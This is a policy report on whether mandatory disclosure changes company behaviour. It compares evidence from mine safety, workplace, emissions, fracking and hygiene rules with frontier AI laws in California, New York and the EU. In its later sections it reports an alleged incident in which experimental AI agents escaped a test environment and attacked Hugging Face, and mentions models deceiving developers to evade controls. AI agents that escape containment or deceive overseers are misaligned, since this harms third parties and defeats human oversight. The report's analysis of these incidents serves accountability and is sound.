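The 1989 law on enforcement orders suggests that publishing a regulator's findings about an AI developer could make the regulator act sooner, even if customers and investors ignored the findings. That would work only if the regulator had the power to act. Bank supervisors have that power, and depositors' withdrawals add to the pressure they can apply.

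Future disclosure rules for AI could be easier to study than most of the rules for banks and listed companies. Leuz urges regulators to design rules so that their effects can be evaluated later, for example by introducing them in stages, setting thresholds or running pilots. A government could require half of the AI developers it regulates to publish a risk limit this year and the rest next year. But only twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, compared with the 230 banks and 66,000 borrowers in Bischof and colleagues' study. If those twelve were split into two groups of six, a change of chief executive at one company could easily hide the rule's effect or be mistaken for it.

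## Has publishing safety and pollution records changed what firms do?

Miners and people who live downstream from gas wells have fewer ways to respond to bad news than bank depositors, who can move their money, so their position is closer to that of the public facing AI risk. Governments have long required companies to publish records of their accidents, safety violations and pollution, and researchers have checked some of the results against evidence that the companies didn't produce, such as water samples. In several of the best studies, companies reduced the harm by about a tenth.

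### Records that were already public

American mine operators must report safety information to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), a federal agency that publishes the records on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the SEC to repeat much of this information in their financial reports. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) sets out what they must include, such as violations, legal actions and deaths. An owner must also file a separate notice if it receives an "imminent danger order", which MSHA issues for particularly serious breaches.

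*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. The records were already public, so the comparison shows the effect of making known information more prominent. At the mines covered by the rule, safety citations fell by about 11%, injuries by 13% and productivity by 0.9%, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*

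Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* says the researchers examined the reports of 151 SEC-registered mine owners and counted citations per hour of inspection. A fall in total citations could simply have meant that inspectors spent less time at these mines. Operators report injuries themselves, so those figures are easier for a company to manipulate than citations, which inspectors write, but both fell by similar amounts.

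Suppose the covered mines would otherwise have produced 10 million tonnes of coal and had 100 injuries in a year. The estimates imply 13 fewer injuries and, with the same workforce, 90,000 fewer tonnes of coal. Whether the avoided injuries justify the lost output depends on how serious they were. The lost output is also some evidence that the mines changed how they worked, since a company that changed only its paperwork would have had no reason to dig more slowly.

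Investors' reactions may explain why publishing the same safety record a second time, in SEC filings, made a difference. Chicago Booth reports that when a company disclosed an imminent danger order in an SEC filing, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on MSHA's website. The median share price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse. Fund managers who regularly read SEC filings may not check MSHA's website. But Awuah-Offei et al. (2020), in *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets*, compared mining companies' share prices with those of their peers and found no significant effect from the safety disclosures. They call this result preliminary and want to test it on more disclosures. So far, the evidence that mines became safer is stronger than the evidence about why they did.

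Woody objects that the law can't make mining safe while it exempts owners not registered with the SEC. The law could also lead companies to get rid of dangerous mines instead of improving them. Registered owners were more likely than others to shut such mines, which protects the people who would have worked there. If an owner sold a dangerous mine to a private company instead, the owner's safety record would improve just as much as if it had shut the mine, but the miners would be no safer.

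Britain's carbon reporting rule also publicised information that people could already find. Since 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK have had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Power stations, steelworks and other large sites already had their emissions checked by accredited outside verifiers and reported them to a public European register. But the register listed emissions by site, so anyone who wanted a company's total had to find out which sites it owned and add up their emissions.

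*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared companies covered by the British rule with listed companies elsewhere in Europe from 2009 to 2018. The covered companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, without any significant change in their gross margins. For the median company, which emitted a million tonnes a year, that would be about 80,000 tonnes. Companies with many sites, or with operations across several countries and industries, tended to cut less. An earlier draft of the paper estimated a cut of 14–18%, so the estimate depends a good deal on how researchers make the comparison.

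The register's great advantage is that verifiers measured emissions the same way before and after the rule. But it covers only direct emissions from European sites. A factory that shuts its own generator and buys electricity will appear to have cut its emissions, even if a power station elsewhere burns more gas to supply it. The European system also caps total emissions and lets companies trade the right to emit. A British company that emitted less could therefore sell its spare allowances to a German company that wanted to emit more. Total emissions would not fall, but the gap between the two companies would widen, making the British rule look more effective than it was. British power producers also paid a separate charge on their emissions during this period, which gave them another reason to cut.

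Other researchers have found cuts too. Downar and colleagues discuss two more studies of the British rule and one of an American rule that made large facilities report their emissions. The American study had to estimate the facilities' emissions before reporting began. Williams (2025) reviews the evidence from both countries in *Does Climate Disclosure Work to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* and concludes that it justifies "cautious optimism".

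### Pressure from workers and neighbours

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect only a tiny share of the workplaces it regulates. In 2016, it and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of about 8 million. OSHA tries to get more out of its inspections by publicising the worst results. Since May 2009, its regional offices have followed a common policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection leads to a fine above $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the others. Some offices were already doing this under their own rules. In April 2009, for example, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Georgia $73,275, and the local newspaper ran the story on the day of the press release.

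In most regions, OSHA would issue a press release about a $41,000 fine but not a $39,000 one, although the two workplaces were probably about equally dangerous. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure how publicity affected other workplaces nearby. OSHA had told only its own staff about the cutoff, so companies had no obvious reason to bargain for a fine just below it. Johnson found that after a press release, the other workplaces complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

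According to the Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, a press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres. The effect was smaller further away, but Johnson could still detect it at 50 kilometres. An earlier draft, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), conservatively estimated that a press release was worth 40 inspections or more. Even 40 would be a large effect for a page of text, but the gap between the two estimates is a reason not to rely too heavily on the later estimate of 210.

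Johnson's draft also examines why managers responded. In areas with strong unions, workplaces improved a great deal after a press release about a neighbour, whether or not their own staff belonged to a union. Workplaces in areas with weak unions showed no improvement. Managers therefore seem to have feared that their workers would use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. If they had mainly feared another OSHA visit, they would probably have responded in both kinds of area.

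Business customers may also have had some influence. The Sanford School reports that Starbucks stopped doing business with a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA issued a press release about the manufacturer. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) warns that press releases may become less effective as unions and local newspapers decline.

People outside a company can also apply pressure, as they did over fracking. Fracking companies pump fluid into deep rock to crack it and release oil or gas, and the wells produce large amounts of toxic, salty wastewater. From about 2010, many American states made companies disclose each new well's location, its operator and the chemicals used. Some people doubted that disclosure alone would change anything.

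Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, tested the effect by looking at rivers and streams instead of the companies' disclosures. They collected 325,351 surface water measurements from 2,209 watersheds (areas that drain to a common point) in 16 states between 2006 and 2019, and looked for four salts typical of fracking wastewater. Because states introduced their disclosure rules at different times, the researchers could compare watersheds with fracking to nearby ones without it, before and after each rule.

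Salt concentrations fell by 9–14%, a statistically significant drop for three of the four salts. The timing also fits, since the usual spike in salt levels 91 to 180 days after drilling starts, when a well brings up large amounts of wastewater, shrank by 22% after the rules came in. Spills and leaks became less common. Bonetti and colleagues found no significant fall in watersheds that had only conventional wells, which the rules didn't cover, so a general slowdown in drilling is an unlikely explanation. Operators drilled slightly fewer new fracking wells, but most of the improvement came from running them more cleanly.

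Soon after the rules took effect, local newspapers wrote more about the environmental effects of fracking, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Water quality improved most in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group, and where listed companies owned more of the wells. Counties with an environmental group probably differ from others in other ways too, so the evidence that public pressure contributed is weaker than the evidence that the water became cleaner. But it agrees with what Johnson found about unions, in that publication had the most effect where people who already cared about the harm could make trouble for the company.

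### When the record improves but the harm may not

A 1986 law requires American factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. Reported releases have fallen a long way, which people often cite as the great success of disclosure. Bonetti and colleagues point out that studies of this rule can look only at the years after disclosure began, so it is hard to know whether pollution was already falling.

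It is also hard to know how much of the reported fall was real, because the law lets factories estimate their releases instead of measuring them. Suppose a factory uses 5,000 tonnes of solvent a year and assumes that 2% evaporates, so it reports 100 tonnes. If it changes that assumption to 1.4% the next year, it reports 70 tonnes, a fall of 30%, even though it releases as much as before. Fung and colleagues found that some manufacturers did lower their figures this way. Others made real cuts, and the reports alone don't show how much of the total fall came from each.

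Companies and professionals can also improve their records without misreporting anything, by avoiding hard cases. In the 1990s, some American states published the death rates of heart surgery patients by hospital and surgeon. A 2003 study by Dranove and other economists found that these report cards left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients.

Suppose, for example, that a surgeon operates on 90 fairly healthy patients, each with a 1% chance of dying, and 10 very sick ones, each with a 20% chance. On average, 2.9 of the 100 die. If the surgeon refuses the 10 sickest patients, the published death rate falls from 2.9% to 1%. But if each of those 10 has a 40% chance of dying without the operation, an average of four die instead of two, and none of these deaths appears on the surgeon's record. Statisticians try to prevent this by adjusting the rates for how ill the patients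 were, but surgeons can often see warning signs that the data don't include.

Restaurant hygiene grades are probably the most famous success story in this field, but the main health benefit claimed for them has not held up. In a 2003 study, the economists Jin and Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% in Los Angeles County, relative to the rest of California, after grading took effect in January 1998. They also found that inspection scores improved and customers responded. Nearly thirty places around the world, including New York City and South Korea, later adopted grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited the hospital figure in 61% of the debates they identified over whether to adopt them.

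Ho and colleagues collected many more years of data and found another explanation. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California a few years before grading began. Much of it apparently came from contaminated eggs at a single ranch. Egg producers tightened their safety practices, and cases were already falling when the first grades appeared.

Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak but did not grade restaurants. Its salmonella cases fell from 20.3 per 100,000 people in 1997 to 12.0 in 1998, while those in Los Angeles fell from 20.0 to 16.1. When Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's original method to the southern counties outside Los Angeles, they found the same "effect" of grading, although none of those counties had changed its policy.

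Jin and Leslie also used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, but their calculation wrongly assumed that these and food-related illnesses would follow the same trend outside Los Angeles. Hospital admissions for food-related illness were falling while those for the other digestive illnesses were rising. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and compared Los Angeles with the rest of southern California, they found no effect of grading on hospital admissions.

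Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They still found a clear fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but agreed that the difference from the rest of southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants throughout the region.

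*Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) gives good reasons to doubt that it did. Any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually, because inspectors needed time to visit more than 20,000 restaurants there. Instead, hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell equally across Southern California, a region of more than 55,000 square miles, from the first quarter of 1998. This continued a decline that had begun after 1994, which the outbreak explains much more simply than grading does.

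Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, but other research suggests that customers react to the scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive another one.

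Higher inspection scores are harder to interpret, because inspectors may become more lenient once a grade can hurt a business. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that they did. It also describes Ho's earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge*, which covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. A restaurant may go from a B to an A because it cleaned its kitchen or because its inspector was more lenient. The hospital figures mattered so much because they seemed to rule out the second explanation.

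### The cases compared

| What the public could read | Who used it | Did anyone verify it? | Effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety records in financial reports | Probably investors | Partly: inspectors issued citations, but operators reported injuries | Citations down about 11%, injuries down 13% | Productivity down 0.9%; owners more likely to close dangerous mines |
| Press releases about large safety fines | Workers, local newspapers, some business customers | Yes, by OSHA inspectors | 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within 5 km | None established, but no improvement where unions were weak |
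| British companies' total carbon emissions | Unclear; possibly investors, customers and staff | Yes, for the direct emissions studied | Emissions down about 8% relative to European peers | No significant change in margins; some emissions may have moved elsewhere |
| American factories' toxic releases | Local residents, campaigners, newspapers, investors | Mostly not; factories could estimate | Reported releases fell, but the real fall is uncertain | New estimation methods; possible switch to unlisted chemicals |
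| Location, operator and chemicals of fracking wells | Local newspapers, campaigners, residents | Operators made the disclosures, but researchers tested the effect with water samples | Salts in surface water down 9–14%, fewer spills | Slightly fewer new wells |
| Restaurant hygiene grades | Diners | Yes, by inspectors, though inconsistently | Higher inspection scores; no reliable evidence of less illness | Grade inflation |
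| Death rates after heart surgery | Patients and the doctors who referred them | Yes, states calculated them from hospital data | Society worse off overall, according to Dranove and colleagues | Surgeons and hospitals avoided very sick patients |

Looking at how a company can improve its figure helps more to distinguish the successes from the failures than verification alone. States checked the surgical death rates, yet publishing those did the most harm. A mine owner can prevent injuries, close a dangerous mine or sell it, and only the first two protect miners. A surgeon can become more skilful, but that takes years, and turning a patient away is much quicker.

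### When publication works

According to ECGI, Christian Leuz, one of the researchers on the fracking study, said in a 2025 lecture that disclosure works only if the information reaches people in time and they notice it, can understand it and believe it. Hygiene grades meet these conditions about as well as anything could, yet they had no reliable effect on illness. The conditions may be necessary, but they don't seem to be sufficient. It also matters whether the company's response reduces the harm. If contaminated eggs cause most of the illness, a restaurant can scrub its floors and get an A without preventing much of it.

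Leuz advised governments to concentrate on large, measurable harms that companies impose on others and that publication could plausibly reduce. Carbon emissions fit this description well. He and two colleagues put a standard price on the damage from each tonne of carbon and found that, on average, companies' emissions did damage equal to 44% of their operating profits. The figure varied greatly, even between companies in the same narrow industry.

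Disclosure can make that variation visible. Suppose one cement maker does £30 of climate damage for every £100 of profit, and a rival does £90. From published figures, the worse company's managers could learn how far behind they are, and campaigners would know which company to criticise first. The managers could also study how their rival does less damage. But the comparison is possible only because everyone counts tonnes of carbon in the same way.

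Leuz also discussed a survey in which only a minority of asset managers were willing to accept lower returns for environmental or social benefits. He therefore sees disclosure as a foundation for other policies. Governments can tax emissions more easily once companies report them, and a tax can lead companies to make cuts that publicity would not.

The successful rules were also narrow, and each specified exactly what companies, or OSHA's regional offices, had to publish, often in numbers. Governments usually chose these items because they expected publication to embarrass someone. A general duty to "describe your risks to society" would leave companies far more room for boilerplate, so a government that introduced one shouldn't expect the same results.

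Even where publishing records leads firms to improve, the typical improvement is about a tenth, which may be much too small. A factory that emits ten times the safe level would still emit nine times that level after a 10% cut. The 73% fall in workplace violations is an exception, but it came from a regulator that publicised breaches of existing rules and could fine the next offender.

### Outcomes and forecasts

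Nearly all these records describe past events, such as injuries, deaths, broken rules or gas emissions, whereas an AI developer's risk assessment mostly forecasts events that may never happen. This makes publication less likely to change what firms do, and makes it harder to tell whether it has.

A mine owner who wants to report fewer injuries has to prevent them, hide them or get rid of the mine, and injuries are hard to hide. An AI developer can lower its estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by changing an assumption. The solvent factory lowered its estimate in much the same way, but its neighbours could at least hire someone to test the air, while nobody can measure the yearly probability of a catastrophe directly.

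Ho and colleagues also had trouble measuring the effect of grades on actual illnesses. When they planned a trial of restaurant grading in Seattle, they found that even a real 20% fall in hospital admissions would be hard to detect, because admissions were few and fluctuated a lot. Los Angeles, a county of millions, had only about 213 salmonella admissions a year in the late 1990s. There have been no AI catastrophes so far, and there would probably still be none next year if publication had halved the risk.

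Forecasts also make poor news stories. A local newspaper can report that a poultry plant had no guardrails, and workers at the next plant can check whether theirs has any. If a developer doubles its estimate of the yearly chance of some catastrophe, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, few readers could picture the difference, and none could check it by looking around them.

The fracking rules come closest to being an exception. They made companies disclose where they drilled and what they pumped into the ground, but not how much they polluted, and the water still became cleaner. AI developers could also publish their practices, such as which safeguards they use and which tests they run. But campaigners near a fracking well could check for pollution themselves by testing the local stream for salt. Disclosing AI safeguards would help outsiders most if they could also test whether those safeguards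 work.

Developers could also report some outcomes, such as how often people got round a safeguard last quarter, how often a model took a harmful action without permission, and how often the company broke its own safety framework. A regulator could verify these events and publicise the worst, as OSHA does. Because there are so few frontier developers, every rival would soon hear about them.

Such a record would have familiar weaknesses. A developer could report fewer failures by looking for fewer, or by withdrawing from the uses where failures are most common and leaving them to a less careful company. Small failures may also be a poor guide to large ones. For example, fixing the stairs in a mine can halve the number of sprained ankles, but it doesn't change the chance of a methane explosion.

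## What must AI developers publish by law, and what happens if they do not?

California, New York and the European Union all have laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to write down how they handle catastrophic risk. Such a law can require a company to publish a policy, to follow the policy it has published, or to keep the risk below some level. Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for help with biological weapons. It tests one, finds that the model would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly attack, and releases it anyway. The developer has published a policy and followed it, so only a limit on risk would have stopped the release.

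### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and the security of unreleased models. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card.

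The company must then follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These rules made previously voluntary promises legally binding.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A risk limit needs both a severity and a probability, and this definition gives only a severity. A developer could publish an estimate that its model has a 1-in-100 chance per year of contributing to such an incident, then release the model without breaking any rule in SB 53.

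When assessing risk, a developer can exclude information that its model gives out if people can already find it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A company therefore can't use this exclusion for a weapon recipe just because a rival's chatbot would supply it too, which rules out one version of the marginal-risk argument.

Much of the most useful information goes only to officials. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's records law, but the office must publish anonymised totals each year, starting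 in January 2027.

Officials also depend on the companies' staff, because an outsider can see that a company has published a framework but usually can't see whether anyone follows it. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates on what the company has done about each one.

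Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company covered. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers lowered the maximum from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill and added an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

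### New York's RAISE Act

New York made a similar retreat. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that text before it took effect and replaced it with duties modelled closely on California's. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

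"Unreasonable" is a vague standard, and a court would have had to decide what it meant after the fact. Still, both states considered requiring developers to keep risk below some level, but ended up requiring them to publish a policy and follow it.

The New York law is stricter than California's in a few places. A developer must describe its practices "in detail" and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has happened. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives the reports and may share them with other agencies without making them public. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange such reports securely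 over a platform that financial regulators already use.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement of its ownership and pays a share of the office's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue.

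The office's power to write rules may prove more important. It can consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, so it could arguably require each developer to state how much risk it accepts. But the office is very new and made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

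### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, is a tenth of the American figure (DLA Piper, 2025). Developers of models above that threshold must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and from August 2026 the Act allows the European Commission to fine developers that break them. The delays the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as its rules for hiring software.

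The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) fills in the details for companies that choose to sign it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

The Code is the only one of these texts that requires companies to set criteria for acceptable risk. Before proceeding with a model, a signatory must compare each systemic risk with criteria it has written down in advance, allow a margin of safety, and judge whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must reduce the risk or hold the model back. But the company chooses the criteria, and a capability threshold could qualify even though it doesn't specify a probability of harm. This helps explain how companies could sign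 the Code in 2025 without any of them publishing a full risk tolerance by year-end.

The public may never see the criteria in full, because signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Europeans are therefore entitled to read less than Californians, who can read a developer's framework apart from redactions, but the European regulator gets to read more.

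The European Commission also has much stronger powers. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company publish its policy? | Yes | Yes, in detail | Only a summary, where needed |
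| Must it follow the policy? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs the Code |
| Must it keep risk below a level? | No | No | It must mitigate risk, and signatories must judge the remaining risk acceptable |
| Who sets the level? | Nobody | Nobody | The company |
| How soon must it report serious incidents to officials? | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Who can seek or impose a penalty? | State attorney general | State attorney general; the new office for failures to register | European Commission |
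| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

### Could federal law sweep the state laws away?

Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it. A House draft from June 2026 would impose such pre-emption for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). President Trump's administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without new legislation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has opposed each attempt since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State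 AI* (2026).

After the November elections, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard had become possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). The patchwork is growing, with an Illinois law, SB 315, due to take effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes a federal lawsuit against another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law forces it to give up trade secrets and to speak against its will. If courts accept the second argument, a rule requiring companies to state how much risk they accept could also be vulnerable. American courts are generally more willing to uphold duties to disclose plain facts than duties to disclose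 judgements, and a statement of acceptable risk is closer to a judgement than the date of an accident is.

### Alleged breaches in California

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated as "high" cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the claim. The company argued that the framework required the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work alone for long periods, and it thought this model lacked that ability.

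So the dispute was over the wording of a document that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. A developer has 30 days after materially changing its framework to publish the new version with a justification, so it can act on a weaker policy before anyone outside the company has read it. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, so the watchdog could do little more than complain.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a more serious matter, an attack that July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments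 with robust monitoring. The complaint calls those assurances misleading and alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a nuisance statute, which are both much older than SB 53 but give the state stronger remedies. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so a court that found 10,000 violations could impose $25 million. The state is also asking for an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53 provides only for fines, apart from its rules protecting employees.

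SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. When lawmakers narrowed the bill, they limited several kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. Losing control of a model counts if someone is injured or killed. An attack that hurts nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Under this definition, it may not have had to report most of those incidents.

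The duty to publish has a similar gap. A developer must publish a report when it makes a model available to others, but these agents ran on experimental versions that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI would have sent any risk assessment of their internal use to the emergency office in confidence.

California's suit also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The attorney general says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is right, California had trouble finding out how many incidents there had been, even with a transparency law.

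### When a safety claim becomes evidence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on a company's published claims without an AI law, because it has authority over unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, a CBS News report from October 2026, says the agency was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. It had reportedly asked for documents on their safety incidents and safeguards.

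Suppose a developer's website says "we test every model in an isolated environment", and investigators find that it connected some of them to the internet. The FTC could treat the claim as deceptive if it was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. If the developer had said nothing, the agency would probably have to make the harder case that the testing itself was unfair. That requires proof that the testing caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits didn't outweigh it.

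Liability of this kind gives a company a reason to be honest, but also a reason to say less. Suppose a developer promises to review the logs of every training run within 24 hours, which brings in $2 million a year from cautious customers. Its lawyers estimate a 5% chance each year that staff will miss a deadline and the company will have to pay for it. At SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected cost is $50,000 a year, so the company leaves the promise in place. If a deception case would cost $100 million, the expected cost is $5 million a year, which is more than the promise brings in. The company might then replace the promise with "we take monitoring seriously" and still review its logs exactly as before.

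SB 53's small fines alone are therefore unlikely to stop companies from disclosing information, but they give a company's lawyers some reason to prefer vague promises to a precise limit.

Lawmakers can counter this by specifying what a company must say. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover certain topics, such as security and outside evaluators, but lets the developer decide how much detail to give. A law could instead require a number in a fixed form, such as the highest yearly probability that the company will accept of more than 50 deaths. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would help, because a company could give an honest but uncertain estimate without much fear of being sued under SB 53 if it proved wrong.

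### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City required assessments of algorithms earlier, for a much easier problem. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first in the country to regulate automated hiring tools, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers who use such a tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias each year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

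The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might well be breaking others.

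In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it covers an employer only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the company ignored the rule, decided that it didn't apply or has no such tool, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

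Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, or employers with bad results may not have published them. An employer could avoid publishing by dropping the tool or by deciding that a recruiter's involvement took it outside the law. Publishing a poor ratio exposes an employer to a discrimination lawsuit, whereas the city's fines for not publishing start at $500 or less.

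Enforcement relied heavily on complaints, but job applicants rarely know that software has rejected them. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

AI developers are less able to avoid disclosure this way, because whether the American laws cover them depends on computing power and revenue. But a developer that learned to train an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations would not have to publish a report on it. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

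### Risk assessments by large online platforms

Like the frontier AI laws, the EU's Digital Services Act covers a small group of very large companies. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks to elections, children and public health. They must take reasonable and effective measures against those risks, pay for an independent audit and publish the results. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Neither the Act nor the AI laws define an acceptable level of risk.

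The first 19 services that the Commission designated had to complete their assessments in 2023, but the public could not read them until around November 2024, after the audits. An AI developer might replace its best model several times in that period. A coalition of civil society groups, in *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessment Reports* (2025), complained that the platforms' reports gave too little attention to risks from the platforms' own design, such as how they recommend content, and too little data to show whether the safeguards worked.

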